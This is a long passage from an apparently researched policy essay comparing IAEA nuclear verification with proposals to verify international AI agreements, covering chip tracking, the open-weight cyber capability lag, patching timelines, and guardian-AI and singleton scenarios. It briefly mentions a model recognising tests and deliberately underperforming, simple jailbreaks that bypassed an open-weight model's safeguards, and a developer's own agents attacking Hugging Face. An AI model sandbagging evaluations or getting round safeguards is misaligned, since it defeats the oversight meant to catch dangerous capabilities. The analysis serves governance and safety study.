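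The IAEA (2026) aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month, plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and low-enriched uranium within a year. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that these times should roughly match how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts if it had everything else ready.

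### Iraq, North Korea and South Africa

Iraq exploited the agency's focus on declared facilities. Its engineers worked on a bomb in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and Baker recounts that the programme came to light only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. Within months they had found machines for enriching uranium, and at one site they photographed trucks taking the machines away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Governments also supplied intelligence, but the biggest change was the inspectors' wider access.

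The IAEA responded in 1997 with the model text of the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement. A state that adopts it declares more of its activities, such as making centrifuges, and admits inspectors to those sites at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can also ask to take samples almost anywhere else. Baker found no known case of a state building a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the protocol applied. Under the older agreements alone, inspectors missed secret sites in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. This record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because few states have tried to cheat under the stricter rules and an undetected plant would not appear in it.

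Inspectors in North Korea used radioactive decay to check the government's account of its plutonium. In 1992, the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams from spent fuel, in a single operation in 1990. One isotope in such plutonium, plutonium-241, decays into americium with a half-life of about 14 years, a rate North Korea had no way to change. Separation removes any americium that has already formed, so the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The ratio is about 5% after one year and 10% after two. The inspectors' samples had several different ages, so North Korea had separated plutonium more than once and probably had more than it admitted.

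South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and taken them apart before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. After its president disclosed the arsenal in 1993, inspectors compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that the government had kept any uranium back. The inspectors depended on South Africa's cooperation, because without the records they could have measured the remaining uranium but not worked out how much the plant had produced.

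### Checking a warhead without learning its design

Before a state dismantles a warhead under a treaty, inspectors must confirm that it is genuine, but the state will not reveal the design. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution that applies the idea of interactive proofs to physical objects. It compares the warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors already trust, perhaps because they picked it at random from a deployed missile.

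1. Out of the inspectors' sight, the owner prepares two identical sets of neutron detectors and gives each detector a secret starting count. Where a real warhead would let 300 neutrons through, the owner starts the detector at 700.
2. The inspectors choose at random which set goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the one under test.
3. A neutron beam passes through each warhead into its detectors.
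4. The inspectors read the totals. If both warheads are genuine, every detector shows about 1,000, which reveals nothing about the design.

Suppose the second warhead is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through at that point. The detector would show about 1,100, and the difference would stand out because random variation in a count of 1,000 is typically about 32. The owner could adjust one set of detectors to suit the fake, but there is a 50% chance that the inspectors would put that set behind the reference warhead and expose the trick. The chance of getting away with it five times in a row is about 3%.

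*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) describes a demonstration on harmless objects. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) uses five minutes of real neutron measurements to simulate a related test on a weapon's core. No treaty uses such a check yet. The method depends on the reference warhead being genuine, because two identical fakes would pass.

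### Catching a state and stopping it

The IAEA can report a state to the UN Security Council, but it cannot force the state to comply. It also needs help from stronger states to find secret sites. Baker writes that tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites, seem irreplaceable. The IAEA adds credibility, among other things, because other governments are more likely to believe an international inspector than a rival's spies. Its record therefore supports using a weak inspector within a system that includes some of the world's strongest states, but it is much weaker evidence that weak guardians could do the job alone.

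In 1993, the IAEA asked to examine two sites in North Korea where it suspected hidden nuclear waste, and North Korea refused. After years of negotiations and partial agreements, the government expelled the inspectors in 2002, then left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. The inspectors had detected the cheating more than a decade earlier, but no state was willing to risk a war to stop it. In Syria, enforcement came before inspection when Israel bombed a building in 2007. The IAEA concluded years later that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor.

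Iran is the most pressing case. Before Israeli and American attacks in June 2025, it had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which contained about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors that month for their safety. By November 2025 the inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites to carry out inspections, according to the IAEA (2025), but another war began in February 2026.

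In November 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Arab News) reported that inspectors had access only to the Bushehr power plant, and that the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons. A check that should take place within a month was more than a year overdue. Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began in 2025. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that inspectors have never visited the plant and that its exact location remains unconfirmed.

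The agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. When the Council met the next month, Russia and China voted against even adopting the agenda. A more capable inspector might learn more from satellite images, but it still could not weigh uranium in a tunnel it is not allowed to enter.

### Counting chips instead of uranium

AI also has a scarce physical ingredient, the thousands of specialised chips needed to train a frontier model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Another, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three firms make the memory they need. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from a handful of factories.

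To check what the chips do, Shavit proposes that each chip record, at random moments, a digital fingerprint of the part of the model it is working on. The owner keeps a record of the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors then examine a random sample of chips for tampering and test whether the fingerprints match the owner's record, which shows whether the training broke the rules. Cryptography would keep the model and data confidential.

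The number of chips to inspect depends on the size of the training run. Shavit's example is a run of about 10^25 operations in a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. Finishing the run in a month would take about 1,300 chips, or one in 7,800, and each would have a 95% chance of recording a fingerprint in that time. To have a 90% chance of catching at least one, inspectors would have to sample about 19,000 chips a month, or roughly 230,000 a year, because 1 − (1 − 0.95/7,800)^19,000 ≈ 0.9.

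If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, about 230 inspectors would be enough, fewer than the IAEA had in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a newer estimate of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, which would require about 460 inspectors if nothing else changed, still a small organisation. But many existing chips lack the security features the scheme needs, and Shavit leaves several technical problems unsolved.

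Other proposals add more ways to detect cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, includes on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and inspections of chip factories, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence.

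These layers help less if they can fail at the same time, as with the barriers that protect a computer network. For example, a government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

These checks may require a small, trusted computing cluster to rerun parts of the training, but the inspector does not need a frontier model. To that extent, they support the case for weaker guardians.

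### Hidden chips and better algorithms

Finding chips that nobody has declared is much harder. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest but would leave about a million unaccounted for. Satellite images usually reveal a data centre with about 10,000 H100s, because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. A centre with 1,000 has the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

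Published proposals would ban training runs above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. At 10^15 operations a second, an H100's approximate top speed, the time a hidden cluster needs is easy to calculate:

| H100s in the cluster | How hard it is to find | Time for 10^25 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Looks like an ordinary building | 116 days | 32 years |
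| 10,000 | Usually visible unless the owner hides it | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | About a day | 116 days |

Real training would probably take two or three times as long, because chips seldom run at full speed. The comparison still shows why better algorithms make inspectors' work much harder. If a capability that once took 10^27 operations came to need only 10^25, a cluster of 1,000 chips could reach it in months instead of decades. Nuclear inspectors don't have this problem, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall by a large factor every few years.

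*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have authorities find every cluster of more than 1,000 H100s within ten days and every cluster of more than 100 within 100 days. Satellites could not do this alone, so the plan depends heavily on sales records and people who know where the chips are. Intelligence agencies may also be better at finding clusters than the public evidence suggests.

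The draft would also restrict research that advances frontier AI, to slow algorithmic progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check compliance, considering that few experts can advance the frontier today and that their work is likely to be automated. Automation would make a secret project harder to detect, because fewer people would know about it and be able to report it.

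Catching a violation late is also worse with AI than with nuclear material. Inspectors can seize stolen plutonium, but Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model's weights without anyone noticing and run the model on consumer hardware.

### Rules about what a model can do

Counting chips or operations is like weighing uranium, but a treaty might instead ban models with certain dangerous abilities. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards. No comparable measurement can reliably show in advance that an AI system will cause harm.

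Unlike uranium, a model might also react to inspection by recognising a test and deliberately doing badly, and an inspector might need a very capable AI to notice. The parity claim is therefore more plausible for rules about a model's abilities than for rules about computing power. A treaty can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting computing power, but the limit will miss dangerous models that need less.

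### Time to respond

Much of the work on AI verification stops at detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes strong political will and does not cover enforcement. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out the response to a violation. The cases of North Korea and Iran suggest this is a serious omission.

The time available for a response may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier AI development agreed between a leading country and a rival six months behind. Both keep acquiring chips during the pause, so the longer it has lasted, the faster a rival that secretly resumes development can catch up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. The less time the leader has to respond, the more monitoring is needed to deter cheating. In Gan's example, after about 19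 months, or 32 if monitoring is half as expensive, the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries.

These numbers rest on assumptions about how each country values the agreement, so they are not forecasts. But they do show a difference between AI and nuclear inspection. The IAEA can keep a one-month target for decades because turning uranium into bomb parts takes about as long as it used to, while AI inspectors might have to work faster every year.

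Inspectors of AI might also be able to shut down the systems they monitor. The IAEA cannot switch off a reactor, but some proposals include building remote off-switches into AI chips. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any check that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve its use. An inspectorate that could shut down a country's data centres would no longer be weak, even if its own AI were years behind the frontier.

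## Is the threat the strongest AI or the AI that anyone can get?

Criminals who attack a hospital probably won't be using the strongest AI, because its developer can monitor and ban customers. Publishing a model's weights removes that control, and the model's trained refusals are easy to defeat. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests done for Anthropic in which simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own models.

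Most guardians should therefore prepare for the capability floor rather than the frontier. A guardian may still have to match its opponent, as the parity claim holds, but if the opponent uses a model that anyone can download, the guardian can use it too. Matching the opponent then costs no more than running or renting an open-weight model. How much this helps depends on how far the floor is below the frontier and how fast it rises.

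### Measuring the gap

AISI first published a measurement of the gap in cyber skills in July 2026. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking weak encryption. Eighteen required only a technical background, 25 required one to three years of security experience, 19 required three to ten years, and eight required more than ten. At every level, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

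The gap was wider on simulated networks. In ten runs of "The Last Ones", a break-in that AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for hacking. From these results, AISI estimates a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

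The open-weight models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost $0.28. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, though AISI ran the open-weight models through other providers.

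AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In June, GLM-5.2 matched a model from February, but the frontier had moved well past that model by then.

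At first, the jump looked hard to repeat. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten runs. On ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, it achieved full control with none of the 41 flaws, while the leading models did so with 20 on average.

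GLM-5.3 closed much of that gap within weeks. Its developer, Z.ai, announced it on 14 August, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (2026). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that open weights are dangerous, but this result also shows its own model only slightly ahead.

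GLM-5.3 is further behind on a broader measure, an index of cyber ability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored where the closed-weight frontier had been six to seven months earlier. Counted back from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview appeared. GLM-5.3 may therefore have caught up in building exploits but not in other kinds of hacking.

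The lag may also differ outside cybersecurity. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged the model's cyber skills similar to those of a model released four months earlier, but its overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. A lag measured on hacking is therefore a poor guide to when open-weight models will reach a given level in biology or persuasion.

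Even a short lag behind the frontier can greatly reduce what an attacker can do. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a better-protected simulated network with no deliberately planted attack route. Both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model earlier that summer, failed every time. A network like this would have been much safer against an attacker only a few months behind the frontier, but that protection may not last long. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach Astra's level of cyber ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

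### Why the floor keeps rising

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) draws on work by Pilz, Heim and Brown, who observed that better algorithms and chips keep lowering the cost of training a model to a given level of performance. The computing needed to train GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

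Efficiency gains let more developers build capable models, and they also raise the frontier. If training costs keep falling tenfold every two years, a developer with a hundredth of a frontier company's budget can train today's best model in four years. By then, a frontier company with the same budget as today can do 100 times as much training and build a better model. The small developer can therefore reach a dangerous level of capability without catching up to the frontier.

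By this calculation, small developers would be years behind, but the measured lag is only months. The difference suggests that the floor depends mostly on a few well-funded companies that choose to publish their weights, such as Z.ai, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi K3) and DeepSeek. If they stopped, the floor would probably rise more slowly, though nobody could recall the models already released.

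Sytsma (2026), in RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, models how falling costs affect efforts to keep a dangerous capability from people who might misuse it. In the model, actors weigh what the capability is worth to them against the cost of getting it. As the cost falls, more actors find it worth getting, so the authorities have more of them to stop. The burden of enforcement can eventually exceed what the authorities can sustain, even if they never relax the rules.

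Suppose a capability costs $64 million to reproduce and the cost halves every year. An actor willing to pay $1 million can afford it after six years. Export controls that doubled the cost would delay that actor, and every other actor still priced out, by one year. Sytsma concludes that such controls buy time, which governments should use to build defences and to control the other things an attacker needs. In biology, those include DNA and laboratory equipment, which may remain scarce after the models have spread.

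### Using the time before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues against trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, which can concentrate on a few enormous computing clusters, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The second kind gets harder to enforce every year, because a task that needs a world-class cluster today may run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. A permanent ban would therefore take increasingly intrusive surveillance. Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer".

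Toner would lengthen the buffer by delaying the release of open-weight models with new capabilities and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Defenders would use frontier models during the buffer to build better security tools. Many of the other preparations she suggests need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment and planning how to recover from a large cyberattack. She accepts that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking.

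Bernardi and colleagues classify such measures by the stage at which they interrupt harm. Avoidance makes harmful uses of AI harder or more costly, for instance by helping countries prosecute cyberterrorists together. Defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage from a successful attack, as backup power does for a hospital. They also recommend using frontier systems to find and fix flaws faster than widely available systems can exploit them. A hospital wouldn't need its own frontier model under this plan, but someone would need to use one on its behalf.

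Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act on smoking after the harm was widely understood. A few months is very little time for changes that require laws, budgets or new habits.

### Is the lag long enough to fix software?

Software is one of the easier cases because defenders know what they have to do. Suppose a frontier model finds a flaw on the day the model is released, and open-weight models can find the same flaw 120 to 210 days later, roughly AISI's lag of four to seven months. The flaws that Project Glasswing reported took two weeks to patch on average, though developers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public.

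Installing the patch takes longer than two weeks. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, reports that organisations take a median of 43 days, up from 32, to fully resolve flaws that the American government lists as already exploited. They may be even slower with flaws that seem less urgent.

| Time to write the patch | When half of organisations have finished installing it | Time left if the lag is 120 days | Time left if the lag is 210 days |
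|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Day 57 | 63 days | 153 days |
| 90 days | Day 133 | None (13 days late) | 77 days |

The lag is long enough in three of the four cases, but only for the faster half of organisations and only for flaws found on the first day. With a two-week patch and the shorter lag, half of organisations would still be exposed to any flaw that defenders find after day 63. Actual patching has been slower. Almost seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported.

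The calculation applies only to flaws that attackers have to find for themselves. Once a developer publishes a patch, attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was. Aspen Digital cites a dashboard on which the average time from disclosure to exploitation is now less than a day. An attacker doesn't need a frontier model to exploit a disclosed flaw. Kumari describes a test in which GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, combined a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one to make a working exploit. The work took eight hours of the model's time, 20 minutes of a person's time and $20.40.

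For known flaws, the lag therefore gives almost no protection, and an organisation that takes 43 days to install a patch may be exposed for about 42 of them. The NCSC now advises organisations to patch within hours. Installing every patch within a day would save 42 days in each row of the table, even if the defender's AI did not improve.

### Opponents already at the frontier

Preparing for the AI that anyone can get is not enough when the dangerous system is at the frontier. Rules about customer access do not stop a developer's own agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. Toner excludes loss of control from her argument. She writes that societies have often adapted to new tools in the hands of bad actors but have no experience with machines more capable than people.

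A state with its own frontier programme doesn't need to wait for open-weight models either, and can run its models without safeguards. AISI tested the Astra models without safeguards, so their success suggests what such a state might already be able to do. Haigh thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British organisations' networks without human help. But he warns that the test doesn't show that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation. Nobody was defending the simulated network, and a mistake in its set-up gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

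Theft can also eliminate the lag between frontier AI and widely available AI. Bernardi and colleagues warn that frontier models could be leaked or stolen, and note that Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began sharing it with researchers. If each of five frontier developers had an independent 1% chance per month of losing its newest weights, the chance of at least one loss within six months would be 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. A thief who published the weights would immediately raise the widely available level of capability to the frontier. A state would probably keep them secret, which would leave that level unchanged but give defenders another opponent with a frontier model.

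Attackers can sometimes use a frontier model without stealing it, by bypassing the provider's safeguards. Aspen Digital reports that in June 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for 18 days because of concerns about one such bypass. A provider can still ban the user and fix the weakness, which nobody can do for stolen weights.

Attacks that use frontier models may be rare and still cause most of the harm. If 999 of every 1,000 successful attacks used open-weight models and caused $1 million of damage each, while one used a frontier model and caused $10 billion, that one attack would do about 91% of the damage. A small clinic that no state has much reason to attack can reasonably prepare only for attackers using models that anyone can get, but the operator of a national power grid also has to prepare for attackers using frontier models.

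## Does a guardian need a permanent lead or only a head start?

Some protection outlasts the AI that built it. If a frontier model proves a program correct today, a much stronger model cannot make the proof wrong in five years. A defender who needs only this kind of protection could use a frontier model for a few months and then safely fall behind. Other protection becomes less effective over time, so the defender needs a model good enough to keep renewing it.

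### Protection that lasts and protection that wears out

Developers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws. The 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for its data. Languages such as Rust and Java check these limits automatically. After a developer rewrites a program in one of them, even a much better attacker will find no buffer overflows, except where the program turns the checks off or relies on older code.

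A proof such as seL4's lasts only as long as the program stays the same. A defender who could not redo the proof after each change would have to choose between adding features and keeping the program proven secure.

Measles vaccination usually protects a person for life, but a population loses its protection as unvaccinated children are born. Where nobody is immune, one person with measles infects about 15 others, so roughly 93% of people (1 − 1/15) must be immune to prevent an outbreak. If a country with 95% immunity stops vaccinating, and newborns replace 1.3% of its population each year, it falls below that threshold in less than two years.

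Detection rules can stop working much sooner, because an intruder who learns what sets off an alarm can behave differently the next day. Patches are in between, because each one removes its flaw for good but the next version of the program may introduce new ones.

### When one head start is enough

A single head start gives lasting protection if the number of weaknesses is finite, defenders remove them faster than people add new ones, and stronger attackers do not introduce new kinds of attack.

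Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and defenders remove 20% of the remaining flaws each month. If nobody adds any, 262 are left after six months and about five after two years. If programmers add ten a month, 299 are left after six months, and the number eventually settles at 50, when defenders remove ten flaws a month, as many as programmers add. A longer head start would not lower it further. If the defenders then stopped looking, it would rise by ten a month.

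Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that researchers disclosed in January 2018, show how the third condition can fail. Modern processors save time by running some instructions before it is clear whether they are needed, and the attacks used the traces these instructions left to read other programs' secrets. The weakness had existed for years in most of the world's computers. Proofs about software gave no protection because they rely on assumptions about how the processor behaves. Defenders with a head start can remove only the kinds of weakness that they or their model can identify.

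### Anthropic's claim about a new equilibrium

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it predicted that powerful models would help defenders more than attackers once computer security reached a new equilibrium. It added that attackers might gain in the short term if developers released such models carelessly.

In the example above, the equilibrium is the 50 flaws that remain when removals and additions balance. Better models could lower it in two ways. If they doubled the share of flaws that defenders remove each month to 40%, the number would settle at 25. If they also caught nine out of ten new flaws before release, it would settle at two or three. Attackers usually cannot see unreleased code, so they cannot counter the second improvement. This is a good reason to take the prediction seriously.

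The evidence so far does not settle the question. The list of reported but unpatched flaws grew after Project Glasswing began, but those flaws already existed, so the total number of flaws may have fallen even as the list grew. It would be clearer evidence if a new, stronger model found few flaws in programs that older models had already searched. Anthropic also gave no date for the equilibrium, so a bad year or two would not refute the claim.

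The balance will also differ between owners. A browser that updates itself can get close to the developer's equilibrium, but a water company may depend on a controller whose maker has gone out of business. Nobody fixes that controller's flaws, while attackers get better at finding them. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect slow patching to leave attackers with the advantage against critical infrastructure. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for well-maintained software but doubtful for the old systems that hospitals and utilities often run.

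### How long a lead lasts

For protection that wears out, what matters is how fast the guardian improves. Suppose the capability of attackers' AI, measured by the length of the tasks it can complete, doubles every four months. A guardian with a six-month lead starts out 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, times as capable. What happens next depends on its own rate of improvement:

| Guardian's capability doubles | Ratio to attacker after 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months | Attacker draws level |
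|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 4 months | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | Never |
| Every 6 months | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.7 | After 18 months |
| Not at all | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.04 | After 6 months |

A defender can stay at the frontier without developing AI by renting each new frontier model as it appears. Against criminals with open-weight models, that would preserve a lead of roughly four to seven months, the gap AISI measured in cyber skills. But the lead would depend on a provider that can raise its prices, refuse requests or withdraw access.

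Whether a ratio of 2.8 is enough depends on the guarding job.

### Using a lead to stop stronger systems

A guardian could use its lead to stop anyone from building ever stronger AI, instead of keeping up with it. The guardian would then have to outwit the builders and the AI they already have, but not the system they hope to build.

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a guardian of this kind. His AI Nanny would be as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, which he considers only mildly superhuman. It would control a large force of robots, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly increasing its own intelligence. Within 200 years, it would have to hand over control to a more intelligent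 AI. Goertzel's 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that permanently prevents the Singularity, a runaway growth in machine intelligence.

The Nanny stays ahead only by holding everyone else back, so it needs surveillance of the whole world, online and offline. Goertzel accepts that setting it up would take either close cooperation between the most powerful governments or one party imposing it on the rest. He answers the objection that the Nanny might not recognise a technology smarter than itself by comparing the Nanny to an intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. But the comparison leaves out the AI that people building such a technology would already have, which could help them hide their work.

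A single missed project could overtake a guardian that limits its own growth. For the Nanny to have a 90% chance of lasting 200 years, its chance of missing such a project could be no more than about 1 in 1,900 each year.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon also object that making a Nanny safe would mean solving most of the problems of making any superhuman AI safe. Goertzel thinks the Nanny is much easier because it would not redesign itself, and nobody knows how to keep an AI's goals stable while it redesigns itself. He admits that there is no perfect way to specify the Nanny's goals.

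Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, described a far more capable guardian in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001). In his Sysop scenario, a superintelligence (an AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks) becomes something like an operating system for the Solar System. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but trying to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would not work.

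Yudkowsky gives two reasons for having one Sysop instead of many independent superintelligences. The first is that if people keep creating superintelligences, one will eventually be an aggressor and seize everything the others are not defending. If 1% were aggressors, there would be a 95% chance of at least one among the first 300. The second reason, which applies even if attackers never win, is that perfect defences would also protect evil communities. A ruler could torture countless victims, and nobody could intervene.

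The Sysop keeps its lead by growing as fast as it can and by controlling the physical means a rival would need. Its surveillance would have to be total, though Yudkowsky hoped people would not notice it. It would even have to detect whether someone had used a home computer to create an AI capable of suffering. He did not treat the scenario as a goal in itself, and wrote that the case for it would disappear if somebody showed that neither problem existed or that a Sysop would not help.

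The Nanny and the Sysop would each create a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be an AI, a democratic world republic or a dictatorship. Bostrom also counts a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Under such a code, no guardian needs to be more capable than the rest, but people must still be able to detect anyone who breaks it.

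According to Bostrom, whoever gained a decisive technological lead could stop others from catching up, and the resulting singleton might last forever if surveillance and other security technologies prevented internal challenges. Widespread encryption could make that harder. A temporary lead could therefore become permanent, which would be dangerous if the wrong people held it.

EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* defines the term as a position strong enough to allow complete world domination. Whether a technology provides that advantage depends on the opposition, so one that was decisive in the year 1000 might not be today. An agency that gained the advantage might have to use it before everyone else caught up.

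A six-month lead at the pace in the table would probably fall far short of a decisive advantage. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a discussion of Bostrom's later book, one reader argued that a project with a billion-dollar budget could win without producing most of the world's output, for example by overpowering the main armies or stealing. Paul Christiano replied that a 10,000-fold productivity gain would still give the project only a modest share of world output, and that with a 1,000-fold gain it would be smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a decisive advantage would require a fast and unexpected jump in capability.

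If capability translated directly into productivity, a 1,000-fold lead would take ten doublings, or 40 months at four months per doubling. A six-month lead would be enough only if capability doubled about every 18 days. Nobody has observed doubling that fast, but some people expect it once AI takes over AI research.

### Sabotage by the side that is behind

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of a superintelligence, and that each would sabotage the other's project first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The attacks would start with covert sabotage and escalate through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and, if necessary, wider hostilities. States would rely on spies, and later also on inspections, to decide when to act.

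If sabotage works, a power can use it to stop an AI more capable than its own. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Most AI companies have weak security, and their chips come through fragile supply chains. Attacking a data centre with a missile doesn't require a more capable AI. But the sabotage has to come before the rival's AI can defend itself, so the weaker side has to know what the stronger one is building.

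Critics doubt that a country would know when to sabotage a rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers), Jason Ross Arnold argues that Hendrycks and colleagues underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. Their proposed red line is fully automated AI research. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a country can approach this line in small steps, none of which seems to justify an attack, and that there may be little time left to respond once the country crosses it. MIRI also argues that the plan is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

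Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies already spy on rival AI projects, and that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years. They add that vague red lines can still work. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying exactly how destructive, and no one seems willing to test the threshold. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a power grid failure would be obvious, whereas automated AI research can be hidden.

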